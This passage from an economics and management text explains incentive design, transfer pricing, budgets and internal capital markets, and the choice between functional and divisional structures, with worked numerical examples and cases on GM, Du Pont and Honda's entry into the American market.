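| Salary plus $10 per hour of either task, if the firm could measure both | 5 | 5 | $437 |

On a salary, the mechanic doesn't care how he divides his eight hours, so he spends half of them teaching, as his employer asks. A bonus of even $1 per repair makes him repair machines all day. At $10 he works two hours longer, but the firm is still worse off than with the salary. He doesn't dislike teaching, and his interests differ from the firm's only once it introduces the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's result helps explain why many employers pay plain salaries for jobs in which some of the output is easy to count.

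They also suggested grouping tasks by how well the firm can measure them. If the shop has two salaried mechanics who each split their time equally between repairs and teaching, a day's work is worth $566. If one does only repairs, paid at $10 each, and the other teaches all day on a salary, it is worth $589 after subtracting the cost of the extra hours.

Ethiraj and Levinthal object that a single action often affects several goals. If apprentices learn by watching repairs, a hurried repair also teaches them less, and no division of jobs can separate the two effects. They point to studies that found correlations of −0.14 to −0.23 among financial measures such as return on assets and return on equity. Such correlations could not arise if each decision affected only one goal.

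Many firms have instead tried to measure more. The Balanced Scorecard, a 1990s system, adds measures of customers, internal processes and learning to the financial ones. More than 70% of the firms that adopted it use it to set pay, although its inventors advised caution in doing so. The system has no rule for weighting the measures. Employees with many unweighted goals may freeze like the simulated company, but if managers weight the measures and tie bonuses to them, employees may neglect whatever the scorecard leaves out.

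Targets can also improve performance when pay doesn't depend on them. Over decades of research, psychologists have found that people do better with specific, difficult goals than with vague or easy ones. In a field experiment with airline captains, *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* tested performance monitoring, feedback, targets and prosocial incentives, which reward a good cause instead of the employee. The captains saved more fuel, particularly in response to monitoring and targets, and their job satisfaction improved. Fuel is easy to measure, but an experiment like this can't easily show whether the captains gave less attention to something that nobody recorded.

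## Budgets, internal capital markets and transfer prices

Managers who hit their targets still need to settle how much one unit of a company should make for another and how much each should invest. To do this, companies can use transfer prices, which one unit charges another for a good or service, and budgets, which set what each unit may spend or is expected to earn.

### How an internal price can maximize joint profit

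Suppose a company's motor plant supplies its pump factory, and nobody outside the company buys or sells these motors. When the plant makes q motors a day, its marginal cost, the cost of one more motor, is 10 + q dollars. The pump factory's net marginal revenue, the revenue from one more motor minus all added costs except the motor itself, is 40 − 2q dollars. The company gains from another motor as long as 40 − 2q is more than 10 + q, so it should make ten a day, where both equal $20. The gain per motor falls steadily from $30 to zero over those ten motors, so the company earns ½ × 30 × 10 = $150 a day before fixed costs.

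Head office could order ten motors, or it could set a transfer price of 20 and tell each manager to maximize his own unit's profit. The motor plant then makes motors until its marginal cost reaches 20, and the pump factory buys them until its net marginal revenue falls to 20. Both stop at ten, although neither manager knows the other's figures or needs to care about the company's profit. Jack Hirshleifer (1956) worked out the general rule in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* states that the transfer price should be the item's market price or, if there is none, its marginal cost to the unit that makes it.

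Each manager would prefer a different price.

| Who sets the price | Price | Motors a day | Motor plant's profit | Pump factory's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 20 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Motor plant | 28 | 6 | 90 | 36 | 126 |
| Pump factory | 17.5 | 7.5 | 28 | 113 | 141 |

If the motor plant sets the price and both managers do what head office told them, the plant charges $28 and the pump factory buys only six motors. A seventh would cost the company about $17 to make and bring in about $27, but the pump factory won't pay $28 for it.

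Head office needs both units' figures to find the right price, and the motor plant has a reason to misreport its own. If the plant claims that its marginal cost is 19 + q, head office will calculate a price of 26 and a quantity of seven motors. The plant's profit then rises from 50 to 87.5, and the company's falls to 136.5.

This difficulty disappears if outsiders buy and sell the same motors at 28, because nobody in the company controls that price. The plant then makes 18 motors, the pump factory takes six, the company sells the other twelve outside, and the joint profit is 198. A transfer price of 28 is now correct, since the company could have sold every motor the pump factory uses for 28.

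Taxes can give a firm a reason to depart from Hirshleifer's rule. In an example from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Ford might want a low transfer price on engines it builds in Germany, so that more of its profit appears in Mexico, where the tax rate is lower. But managers who trade at that price will trade the wrong number of engines, and the German managers may feel cheated if their bonuses depend on their plant's profit.

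### When to set quantities instead

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a large organization should set a price and when it should order an amount. If head office knows everything, the choice doesn't matter. When a division would make ten motors at a price of 20, setting that price has the same result as ordering ten motors. Setting a price also generally takes as much knowledge as ordering an amount, since head office needs the same figures to work out either number. The choice matters when costs turn out differently from what head office expected.

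Suppose the motor plant's marginal cost is equally likely to be 3 higher or 3 lower than expected, and only the plant finds out which. The best output is then 9 or 11 motors. If head office has ordered 10, output is one motor off either way. If it has set a price of 20 and the pump factory must take whatever the plant makes, the plant makes 7 or 13, which is two motors off. Joint profit averages 150 with the order and 145.5 with the price.

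Now suppose the pump factory's net marginal revenue falls more slowly, as 25 − 0.5q. The expected best output is still ten, but the best outputs after the surprise are 8 and 12. The order is two motors off and the price only one, so the price does better, by 2.25 on average. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices covers both cases:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²),

where σ² is the variance of the surprise in marginal cost (here 9), C″ is the slope of marginal cost (here 1), and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit (here −2 or −0.5). Quantities are better when marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost. Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula as long as it has nothing to do with uncertainty about costs.

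The marginal benefit curve is steep when the parts of an organization must fit together closely. Weitzman's example is a specialized ball bearing that a company like General Motors makes for itself and can't quickly buy elsewhere. If the company makes too few, machines and materials stand idle all along the line. If it makes too many, the extra bearings only sit in storage. Prices work well when the company can easily buy or sell the item outside, or when many units with unrelated costs make the same thing. In the second case, a single price shifts production to the units that turn out to have low costs, whereas a head office that set quantities would have to guess how much to order from each.

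Weitzman wrote that companies almost never use internal prices to control how much their units produce. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale about ten years earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. He thought this counted against economists' usual preference for prices, though he acknowledged that close links among units might be the reason firms exist.

### Budgets as plans, limits and targets

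A single budget often serves as a plan, a limit and a target. The factory uses it to see how much the sales department expects to sell. It also caps what a division may spend. The division manager's superiors judge her by it, and she often has to meet it to earn a bonus.

Andrey Malenko's *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (2011) explains why spending limits can make sense even though they ignore the merits of particular projects. In his model, a division manager wants to run as large a division as possible, and only she knows which projects come up. Head office can audit a project at a cost. Under certain conditions, the best system gives her a spending account that grows over time and lets her use it for any project below a certain size, while larger ones go to head office. The account discourages waste because money she spends on a poor project is not available for a good one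 later.

Michael Jensen argued in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that when a budget also determines pay, managers and their superiors both lie, which strips the budget of the unbiased information a company needs to coordinate its parts. Suppose a division manager expects a profit of $12m and will receive $50,000 if she meets her budget. She tells her superiors to expect $9m. They suspect that she is holding back and claim to need $13m, and the two sides settle on $11m. The factory and the purchasing department then plan around this number, although nobody believes it.

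People also game the results. If the division is slightly short of $11m in December, the manager can offer discounts to customers who order now instead of in January. If it is far short, she will miss the bonus anyway, so she does better to delay sales until the new year. According to the Management And Accounting Web, Jensen also warned that managers who learn to mislead one another may go on to mislead customers, suppliers and Wall Street analysts.

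His remedy was a bonus that rises in a straight line with performance and does not depend on the budget. If the manager earned $5 for every $1,000 of profit, she would gain nothing from a low forecast or from moving sales between months. The company could still set targets. But she would still have a reason to exaggerate a project's prospects to get money for it, because more capital usually means more profit in her division, even if the company had a better use for the money.

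### Schemes that reward accurate reports

In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Theodore Groves looked for pay rules that would make managers of separate units report accurately and act as if they were a team. In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (1979), he and Martin Loeb applied the idea to a company whose head office depends on its divisions for information. Under their proposed scheme, head office treats the managers' reports as true and chooses what looks best for the company. It judges each manager by her division's actual profit, minus any loss her report caused the other divisions, as measured by their own reports.

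Suppose a toy division and a tool division both want the same free month on a shared production line. The toy division would earn $500,000 from it and the tool division $300,000, but only their managers know this. If both managers report accurately, the toy division gets the line. Without the toy manager's report, the tool division would have gotten it, so the toy manager's score is $500,000 − $300,000 = $200,000. The tool manager's report did not change who got the line, so his score is 0.

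If the tool manager claims 600, he gets the line, earns 300 with it, and is charged 500 for the toy division's loss, for a score of −200. If the toy manager claims 900, her score is still 200, because her charge depends only on the tool manager's report. If she claims less than 300, she loses the line and scores 0. Neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports.

A simpler scheme would give both managers a share of the company's total profit. The toy manager then does best to report 500 if she expects the tool manager to be accurate. But if she thinks he will claim 600, she has to claim even more for the line to go to the right division. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* shows that when managers don't mind effort, accuracy is the best policy under the Groves scheme whatever others do, but under profit sharing it is sure to be best only when the others are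 accurate too. The paper also finds that when managers dislike effort and there are no random shocks, a modified Groves scheme can still work, while profit sharing generally does not.

Groves and Loeb assumed that managers know their own divisions perfectly and never shirk. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* (1982) objects that in many models of this kind, managers have no reason to lie. If they don't care which division gets the line, head office can just ask them. Real managers do care, perhaps because a busy division is more pleasant to run, so a scheme's incentives have to outweigh whatever they gain from getting the line. Managers could also collude. If the tool manager reports 0 as a favour, the toy manager's score rises from 200 to 500 and the tool manager loses nothing.

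### Picking winners and paying off losers

In an internal capital market, a firm's head office allocates investment money among its units. Suppose two businesses can each raise $10m. One has only projects that earn 5 cents on the dollar, while the other could invest $20m at 15 cents. As separate companies, they would gain $2m between them. A single company that gave all the money to the better business would gain $3m without raising any more from outsiders.

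Unlike a bank, a head office controls its divisions and can take money from one project to give to a better one. Jeremy Stein called this winner-picking in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997). It can add value even if the firm cannot borrow more from outsiders. Stein's model implies that a head office may pick winners better when it oversees a small and focused set of projects.

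A self-interested chief executive could still divide capital well among divisions. She may want to run a bigger company than the shareholders would like, but for a given size she should prefer a more valuable one. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), accepted this argument and looked for the problem among the division managers. In their model, managers can spend time on what they call résumé-polishing, such as giving speeches at industry conventions, to improve their chances of another job. The manager of a weak division does more of this because he loses little by neglecting his division. The manager of a strong one already has a large budget and little wish to leave. To keep both, the chief executive has to offer the weak division's manager something extra.

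Shareholders would want the chief executive to pay the weak division's manager in cash. Suppose he would stay for either $200,000 in salary or an extra $2m of capital for his division, taken from the strong one, and that moving the capital costs the company $1m in profit. The chief executive could otherwise spend the salary money on things she enjoys, such as travel, and she values a dollar of company profit at 5 cents. Paying him in cash then costs her $200,000, while moving the capital costs her only $50,000, so she gives the weak division the capital.

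This works only if the company has a strong division to take from. If both divisions are weak, moving capital to one manager makes the other more likely to leave, so the chief executive pays both in cash and allocates capital efficiently. Scharfstein and Stein therefore expect the worst distortions where divisions differ greatly and the chief executive has weak incentives. They did not try to explain why such a company stays together, and suggested that many would eventually break up.

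### Evidence from diversified companies

The 1986 collapse in oil prices tested whether a company's units depend on one another for money. Oil companies earned less from oil, but many also owned businesses in unrelated industries, whose prospects should not have changed much. Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) found that these non-oil businesses cut their investment significantly compared with the median in their industries. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

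Calvin Schnure, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, doubted in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997) that a shortage of cash was responsible for the cuts. Of the 26 companies, six had more cash flow in 1986 than the year before, one increased its total investment, and seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow fell. Only the other twelve looked like companies that had simply run short of cash, and most of those raised more money from other sources. Together, the 26 companies increased their cash and securities by more than a quarter, to $31.5bn, and more than half bought back shares. These figures make a cash squeeze unlikely for most of them, but they explain less well why the non-oil units cut back more than their industries did.

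Even if Lamont was right, the link would not prove that the companies invested badly. A company that can't borrow more should respond to a fall in cash by dropping its least valuable projects, whichever unit they are in. The subsidized units may have had poor projects that the parent funded only because it had plenty of oil money, or good ones that no one else would finance.

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, tested whether money goes to the better opportunities inside a firm. Their model of internal power struggles predicted that capital would flow toward good opportunities when divisions are similar, but could flow to the least efficient division when they differ a lot in resources and opportunities. In data on diversified US firms from 1979 to 1993, they found that these firms misallocated investment, and did so more when their divisions' opportunities were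 more diverse. The firms were worth 9.6% less on average than comparable single-business firms, according to NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*, and this discount was larger where the misallocation was greater. Shin and Stulz found that each division's share of investment tended to change little over time, and that diversified firms did not give more to divisions in industries with better opportunities.

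Not all of this is necessarily waste. A division's prospects can differ from its industry's. Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (2005), showed that a firm can trade at a discount even if its head office always funds the divisions with the best prospects, because managers have less reason to bring in money they expect to lose to other divisions. In Rajan and colleagues' model, head office deliberately favours the weaker division to make it cooperate with the others, so the subsidy may be the best available policy. Dai, Giroud and colleagues, in *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, find that a firm should consider its divisions' risk as well as their productivity, and may even sell a productive division to raise cash.

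### Does capital earn the same return in every unit?

If a company maximizes a utility function that rises with profit and can move money freely between two units of equal risk, the last dollar invested in each unit must earn the same return. Otherwise the company could raise its profit by moving a dollar to the unit with the higher return, as in the example of the company that funded the worse of two projects. Using the same hurdle rate everywhere is not enough to equalize returns when head office also rations capital.

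Kehrig and Vincent (2019), in *Good Dispersion, Bad Dispersion*, studied US manufacturing plants using census data from 1972 to 2009. Within a typical industry, a plant one standard deviation above the average produced about 2.5 times as much value from the same capital as the average plant. Almost two thirds of the variance was between plants of the same firm, where a head office could in principle move the capital. They measured average returns, which track marginal returns only if plants in an industry use similar technology, but such large gaps are unlikely to be entirely measurement error.

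They offer a reason why a sensible firm might leave part of the gap in marginal returns alone. Suppose a firm has two identical plants and $5m a year to invest, and can't cheaply raise more. Each time it installs equipment in a plant, the disruption costs $1m, however much it installs. It gets $3m of equipment a year if it invests in both plants every year, and $4m if it alternates between them. In any year, the plant that is waiting has less capital and a higher marginal return, but the firm still does better by making it wait.

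In Kehrig and Vincent's model, an economy in which firms can pool money across plants has about 3% more output than one in which each plant must finance itself, but the variance in returns is 32% higher. They estimated in 2019 that a quarter of the total variance in returns in US manufacturing was of this useful kind, and almost none in emerging economies. In the version they published in 2025, they also conclude that this useful variance is important in the United States.

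Capital therefore earns different marginal returns in different units, but this alone doesn't show that a firm lacks a single utility function. The firm that alternates between its plants still maximizes profit over time. Rajan and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with a single goal of profit. Moving money toward the best opportunities should be more valuable when divisions differ more, yet the firms whose divisions differed most did this worst. By contrast, the allocations of Scharfstein and Stein's chief executive all fit one utility function, in which a dollar of her discretionary budget counts for twenty times as much as a dollar of the company's profit.

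## Central functions or separate divisions

A head office can move capital from one business to another only if the company is divided into businesses, and many companies are divided by type of work instead. In the unitary form, or U-form, one department makes all the products, another sells them, and others handle finance or engineering, so only the top executives are responsible for any product as a whole. In the multidivisional form, or M-form, each division makes and sells its own line of products, while a head office judges the divisions and allocates capital among them.

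### Du Pont and General Motors

In *Strategy and Structure* (1962), the business historian Alfred Chandler described how the M-form arose. One of his main cases was the chemical company Du Pont, which made mostly explosives until the First World War and had separate departments for functions such as production and sales. After the war it expanded into paints and dyes. Salespeople who were used to supplying mines now had to sell to shopkeepers, and when paint lost money, nobody below the top executives was responsible. In 1921 Du Pont gave each product line a division with its own factories and sales force. Chandler concluded that a company's structure has to suit its strategy, and that a company with many different products needs divisions.

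General Motors (GM) reached a similar structure from the opposite starting point. According to the teaching case *Creating GM's Multidivisional Structure*, William Durant founded GM in 1908 and brought in about 25 companies, which kept their own identities and did their own research. In the 1920s Pierre du Pont and Alfred Sloan, who became president in 1923, put a stronger head office over them. *Simply Managing* therefore calls this most famous story of decentralization a case of relative centralization. The division managers still ran their own operations, but headquarters now needed figures to judge them by. Johnson's *Management Accounting in an Early Multidivisional Organization* describes the accounting controls GM developed for this purpose.

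GM overtook Ford in the late 1920s and made a profit every year into the 1970s. Link (2013) describes Chandler's theory of modern management as culminating in this victory over Ford.

### The M-form hypothesis

Oliver Williamson, who gave the M-form its name, turned Chandler's history into a general prediction. His argument rests partly on the limits of top managers' time. Suppose a company has five products, and each needs 20 decisions a month that involve both production and sales. In a U-form company, all 100 decisions can end up with the chief executive. In an M-form company, each division head makes 20, and the chief executive has time to plan for the long run.

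In a U-form company, the head of sales wants more sales and the head of production wants lower costs, and neither is accountable for profit. If they help make the company's plans, they are likely to argue for their own departments. An M-form company can measure each division's profit, and its top executives have no department to defend. Williamson therefore expected large M-form companies to pursue profit more consistently, and at lower cost, than large companies with other structures. In effect, he thought that reorganizing a company could make its choices fit a single utility function more closely.

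Henry Armour and David Teece tested Williamson's theory on petroleum firms between 1955 and 1973 in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance* (1978). Firms with the M-form were more profitable than others while the form was spreading through the industry, but the difference disappeared once each firm had settled on a structure. They took the results as support for the theory, because a better structure stops being an advantage when every competitor that needs it has it, but wrote that other studies would have to confirm the finding.

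The results have another possible explanation. If well-managed firms were the first to adopt a fashionable structure, they would have earned more than their rivals in the early years whether or not the structure helped. Oil is also an unusual industry for the test, because a company's wells supply its refineries and its refineries supply its filling stations, so the company is hard to divide into businesses that can operate separately.

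### How General Motors departed from the textbook

In Williamson's version of the M-form, headquarters makes long-range plans and division managers run daily operations. The sociologist Robert Freeland studied GM's internal memos and its executives' papers, many of which earlier researchers had been unable to see. His book *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* (2000) reports that GM followed this version only briefly in the 1920s. Sloan soon brought division managers into the planning committees. Du Pont, which owned about a quarter of GM's voting stock, objected for decades because it expected managers who helped allocate money to favour their own divisions.

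Sloan contradicted himself about whether operating executives should sit on such committees. In his autobiography he advised companies to keep them off, and described GM's departures from this rule as exceptions. But in a 1945 memo he praised a committee that approved policy and spending and represented every division directly or indirectly. He doubted that any organization could find a better way to apply all its abilities to a problem.

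According to Freeland, Sloan included the divisions in planning to win their consent. Managers who help make a plan have some reason to carry it out well, while those who are only handed one can put in less effort without headquarters easily noticing. This resembles Simon's point that an order works only if the subordinate accepts it. Sloan dropped the policy after the Great Depression, and GM later returned to it. In 1958, after the most profitable decade in its history, the company finally adopted the textbook M-form. Freeland argues that the change destroyed the divisions' consent and contributed to GM's long decline.

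The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly. GM had been losing small-car sales to foreign companies such as Volkswagen since the mid-1950s, before the reorganization. It later faced lawsuits over the Corvair, its own small car, and the 1973 oil embargo. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, blame several other habits, including GM's treatment of its suppliers and factory workers as interchangeable. But they also blame its belief that it could divide expertise neatly among levels of the hierarchy and decide by financial criteria, which is close to the textbook M-form. Freeland's evidence is strongest against the claim that a company must separate planning from operations to succeed, because GM did very well for decades without doing so. It is weaker evidence that the separation caused the decline.

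### One standard or local choice

However a company is divided, it has to choose between having its parts act alike and letting them adapt to local conditions. A carmaker saves money by selling the same model everywhere, but loses customers in countries where people want something different. The example of the chain with two shops shows what the choice depends on. As before, k measures how much a mismatch between the shops' prices matters.

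If each manager sets his own price and knows only his own town, the chain loses at least 2k/(1 + k) on average. Suppose instead that a central pricing office knows both towns' conditions but must set one price for both shops. Its best choice is the average of what suits the two towns. If the right change is an increase of 1 in one town and a cut of 1 in the other, the office leaves the price alone and loses 2, or 1 for each town. If the right change is an increase of 1 in both, it loses nothing. On average it loses 1, and k doesn't affect the loss because the two prices are always the same.

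| k | Each manager sets his own price | Central office sets one price | Central office sets a price for each town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Local choice is better when k is below 1, and the single price when k is above 1. This threshold is lower if conditions in the two towns tend to move together. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2/3.

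The last column shows that a well-informed office loses least if it can treat the towns differently. A single price still makes sense if the chain prints one catalogue or advertises nationally. But the comparison favours the office by assuming it knows what both managers know. In practice it has to ask them, and they may want to influence its decision.

### When managers exaggerate

In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) studied the same kind of company with managers who favour their own divisions. Each division bears half the cost of a mismatch. A manager gives some weight to his own division's profit and the rest to the other's. At 50%, his interests match the company's, and at 100% he cares only about his own division. Under centralization, both managers report to a head office that wants the highest total profit and can choose a different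 price for each shop. Under decentralization, the managers talk to each other and then set their own prices. Nobody can verify what a manager says. The company can't commit in advance to how it will use the reports, so it can't use a scheme like the one Groves and Loeb proposed.

Suppose k is 2, a manager cares only about his own shop, and his town calls for an increase of 1. He expects the other town's condition to be average. If the head office believed the truth, it would raise his price by 0.6 and the other shop's by 0.4. He wants a bigger increase, so he would do best by convincing the head office that his town calls for 1.5. If k is 8, the head office keeps the prices closer together, and he would want it to believe 1.8. The head office knows this, so he can credibly tell it only roughly what his town needs, such as a small increase or a large one. His message becomes less precise as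 his town's condition becomes more unusual.

Managers are more tempted to exaggerate to each other than to the head office. In the same situation, the manager would want his colleague to believe 3 when k is 2, but only 2.25 when k is 8, because a colleague who suffers more from a mismatch needs less persuasion to follow him. As coordination becomes more important, managers therefore tell the head office less and each other more. They always tell the head office more than they tell each other, but the gap shrinks.

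Alonso and colleagues' formulas give the following average losses for the two shops. "Aligned" managers put 60% of the weight on their own shop, and "selfish" managers put all their weight on it.

| k | Aligned managers decide | Head office decides, aligned managers | Selfish managers decide | Head office decides, selfish managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.341 | 0.352 | 0.374 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.920 |
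| 8 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 1.133 | 1.078 |

Alonso and colleagues proved that managers who put less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight on their own division should decide for themselves, however much coordination matters. Nearly aligned managers set prices almost as the company would want, and they communicate better as coordination becomes more important. Moving their decisions to the head office would lose local knowledge and gain little. Selfish managers should also decide for themselves when k is small, but the head office does better when k is large. The choice may make little difference when managers are aligned. At k = 2, both arrangements lose only about 5% more than a company in which everyone knew everything. Wrongly letting selfish managers decide would lose more.

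These results also suggest that greater coherence does not always bring better performance. The head office maximizes the company's expected profit given what it has heard, so its choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. The aligned managers have slightly different aims and know different things, but together they lose less than the head office does.

The case for decentralization is weaker if one manager moves first or the divisions differ in size. Centralization then always wins if coordination matters enough. For any given importance of coordination, though, managers whose interests are sufficiently aligned should still keep control if neither division is much larger than the other. Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested their predictions, but they found some support in company histories. Before 1918, GM's division managers received a share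 of their own division's profit, whatever the corporation earned, and some could gain by acting against the corporation's interests. Sloan set up committees in which the divisions' engineers exchanged ideas, and a bonus plan that also rewarded managers for the corporation's profit. He thought the bonus plan mattered almost as much as the committees. The oil company BP split its exploration business into almost 50 semi-autonomous units in the early 1990s. Like GM, it added groups in which unit heads shared information, and it began to promote people partly for helping other units.

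### Treating divisions differently

Rantakari's *Governing Adaptation* (2008) independently developed a very similar model, in which managers care only about their own divisions unless the company aligns their pay. In this model, the head office's advantage is greatest when coordination is moderately important. If coordination matters very little, managers don't have much to disagree about, and if it matters a great deal, even selfish managers will agree on a common standard, though they may argue over which one.

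Rantakari also allowed divisions to differ in how much they need each other. Suppose one division makes a part that it can also sell outside the company, and another division can't get the part elsewhere. The supplier can do as it likes because its customer will have to adjust. If the two divisions gain equally from adapting to their own markets, the head office may do best to take control of the supplier and leave the dependent division alone. This corrects most of the supplier's bias and still lets the dependent division use its own information. If the dependent division gains little from adapting and mainly needs to fit in, the company may instead let the supplier's manager run both. The company needs less of this control if it pays managers for each other's results.

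This theory offers a different explanation for GM's reorganizations. In the 1920s, GM's divisions sold to different groups of customers and had little need to act alike. In the Depression, buyers wanted cheap cars, so GM standardized its parts and centralized decisions. During the Second World War, the divisions made very different military products and regained their independence. Headquarters then took control again to cut costs, but by the 1960s customers cared more about quality and new technology. Rantakari and Freeland both think the later centralization hurt GM, but for different reasons, and one company's history can't show which mattered more. Three statistical studies that Rantakari cites found less decentralization in firms whose units depend more on one another, which is a basic prediction of his model.

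### Experiments and temporary independence

Yingyi Qian, Gérard Roland and Chenggang Xu argue in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (2006) that the M-form is better suited to experiments because one division can try something while the others carry on as before. In a U-form company, a trial involves departments that serve every product.

Suppose a company has four regional divisions and is considering a new ordering system. In each region, the system is equally likely to earn an extra $4m a year or to lose $6m a year, and one year's use will show which. If the company adopts it everywhere and drops it if it fails, it expects to lose $4m in the first year and gain $8m in the second. If it tries the system in one region first, it expects to lose only $1m in the first year and still gain $8m in the second. The trial is worth less if the regions are so different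 that a success in one reveals little about the others.

In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003), Nicolaj Siggelkow and Daniel Levinthal simulated firms searching for a good set of decisions after their environment had changed. When decisions in one division affected the results of another, the firms that did best in the long run let their divisions decide separately for a time and then brought the decisions back together.

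A small example shows how this could happen. Each cell gives division A's profit and then division B's.

| | B keeps its old product | B makes a new product |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its old product | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A makes a new product | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| A makes a new product with parts B can use | 1, 1 | 2, 5 |

The company earns 4 with both old products. A head office that considers one change at a time will make none, because any one change lowers the total. If the divisions are independent, A switches to its new product to earn 3, which leaves B with nothing, so B switches too. The company now earns 6. But A will not make parts that B can use, because that would cost it 1. If the head office then takes back control, it can order A to make them, which raises the total to 7.

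This sequence works only if the company reunites at the right time. In 1980 IBM set up an independent division to develop a personal computer, and in 1985, after the product's great success, it brought the division back under central control. Its mainframes were still selling extremely well, and some people in the company feared that the new division would harm that business. Rantakari thinks that, in hindsight, IBM should have let the division remain independent, and perhaps given it more say over the rest of the company.

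## Planned and unplanned strategy

IBM's leaders chose to set up the personal-computer division and later to take it back. Companies also change direction without such a decision, through many small choices by salespeople, engineers and middle managers. Their leaders may announce the new direction only afterwards.

### Intended and realized strategy

The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters defined strategy as a pattern in what an organization does, whether or not anyone planned it. Leaders' plans are the intended strategy, and the pattern in the organization's actions is the realized strategy. Where the two agree, the strategy is deliberate. Plans that nobody carries out are unrealized strategy. An emergent strategy is a pattern that develops without intentions or despite them.

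Suppose a chain of bookshops plans to open ten shops but opens only three. One shop manager adds a café, others copy her, and after five years the chain earns most of its money from coffee. The three new shops are deliberate strategy, the seven it never opened are unrealized strategy, and the move into coffee is emergent strategy.

Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treated deliberate and emergent as two ends of a scale, and placed eight types of strategy along it.

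| Type | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders set precise intentions and enforce them with budgets and controls |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader has a personal vision and adjusts it as she learns |
| Ideological | Members share a vision, as in Ouchi's clans |
| Umbrella | Leaders set limits, and members choose freely within them |
| Process | Leaders choose the people, structure and procedures, and leave the content to others |
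| Unconnected | One unit goes its own way, with or without the leaders' approval |
| Consensus | Members adapt to one another until they converge |
| Imposed | Outside forces leave the organization little choice |

Purely deliberate strategies are rare. They require, among other things, that the plan make as much sense to each member, given their own position, as it does to top management, and that politics, technology and markets not interfere much. Christensen and Donovan (2008) think these conditions are seldom all met at once.

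Whether a strategy is deliberate or emergent also depends on whose intentions count. The café was an emergent strategy for the head office but a deliberate one for the manager who installed it. A deliberate strategy can still fail, since people can carry out leaders' orders without producing the results the leaders expected.

### Honda in America

The most famous dispute over these terms concerns Honda's motorcycles. In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) explained to the British government why the country's motorcycle industry was collapsing. Between 1968 and 1974 the British share of the American market fell from 11% to 1%, while Honda's reached 43%. BCG argued that large volumes had lowered Honda's costs, which allowed it to charge less and so sell more. Honda had done this first with small motorcycles and then with larger ones. BCG had no figures for Honda's costs, so it inferred them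 from falling prices.

In 1984 the management scholar Richard Pascale published a very different account, based on interviews with the Honda managers who had opened the American business in 1959. Their leader, Kihachiro Kawashima, told him they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". They brought 300 motorcycles in four sizes and expected the bigger ones to sell. But American riders drove farther and harder than Japanese ones, and the big machines leaked oil and wore out their clutches. That left the 50cc Super Cub, which Honda began selling through sporting-goods and hardware shops. American sales rose from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965. Even the famous advertising slogan, "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", was adopted only after the sales director talked Kawashima out of a rival proposal.

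Mintzberg took Pascale's story as proof that companies learn their strategies before they plan them. Michael Goold, who had worked on the BCG report, replied that BCG had been asked what the British industry could do next, and that the industry was nearly bankrupt and could not afford trial and error.

Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan?*, found problems on both sides. BCG's report has only two short passages on Honda's arrival in America, so Pascale was largely attacking a story that a Harvard teaching case had built on top of it. Pascale left out Honda's experience in Japan, where it had sold small motorcycles through bicycle shops since 1952. Takeo Fujisawa, the partner who ran Honda's business side, had also insisted on entering America first when his managers preferred other markets. One history of Honda reports that Fujisawa intended the Super Cub to be a major product in America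 from the start, which contradicts what Kawashima's team remembered.

The strategy scholar Richard Rumelt judged that BCG's data could not prove Honda had intended its expansion, and that Pascale's data could not rule out a coherent logic behind it. In *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, Kay (2004) thinks that nobody can separate the luck from the design, even in hindsight.

In 1960 the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, equal to about half the motorcycles American Honda sold that year. Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. He had no order to refuse, and he was clearly not taking every opportunity. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) explains the refusal by precedent. In Japan, Fujisawa had dropped a large and profitable customer because he didn't want Honda to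 depend on that customer's production plans. Kawashima had worked under him for years, and said in a later interview that before doing anything he would ask himself what Fujisawa would decide.

On this account the strategy was neither quite deliberate nor quite emergent, because Kawashima acted on what he imagined his superior intended, though his superior had formed no intention. This resembles how culture works in Kreps's theory, where people apply a shared principle to cases nobody foresaw. Relying on an imagined intention also let the two men, on opposite sides of the Pacific, act consistently with little communication.

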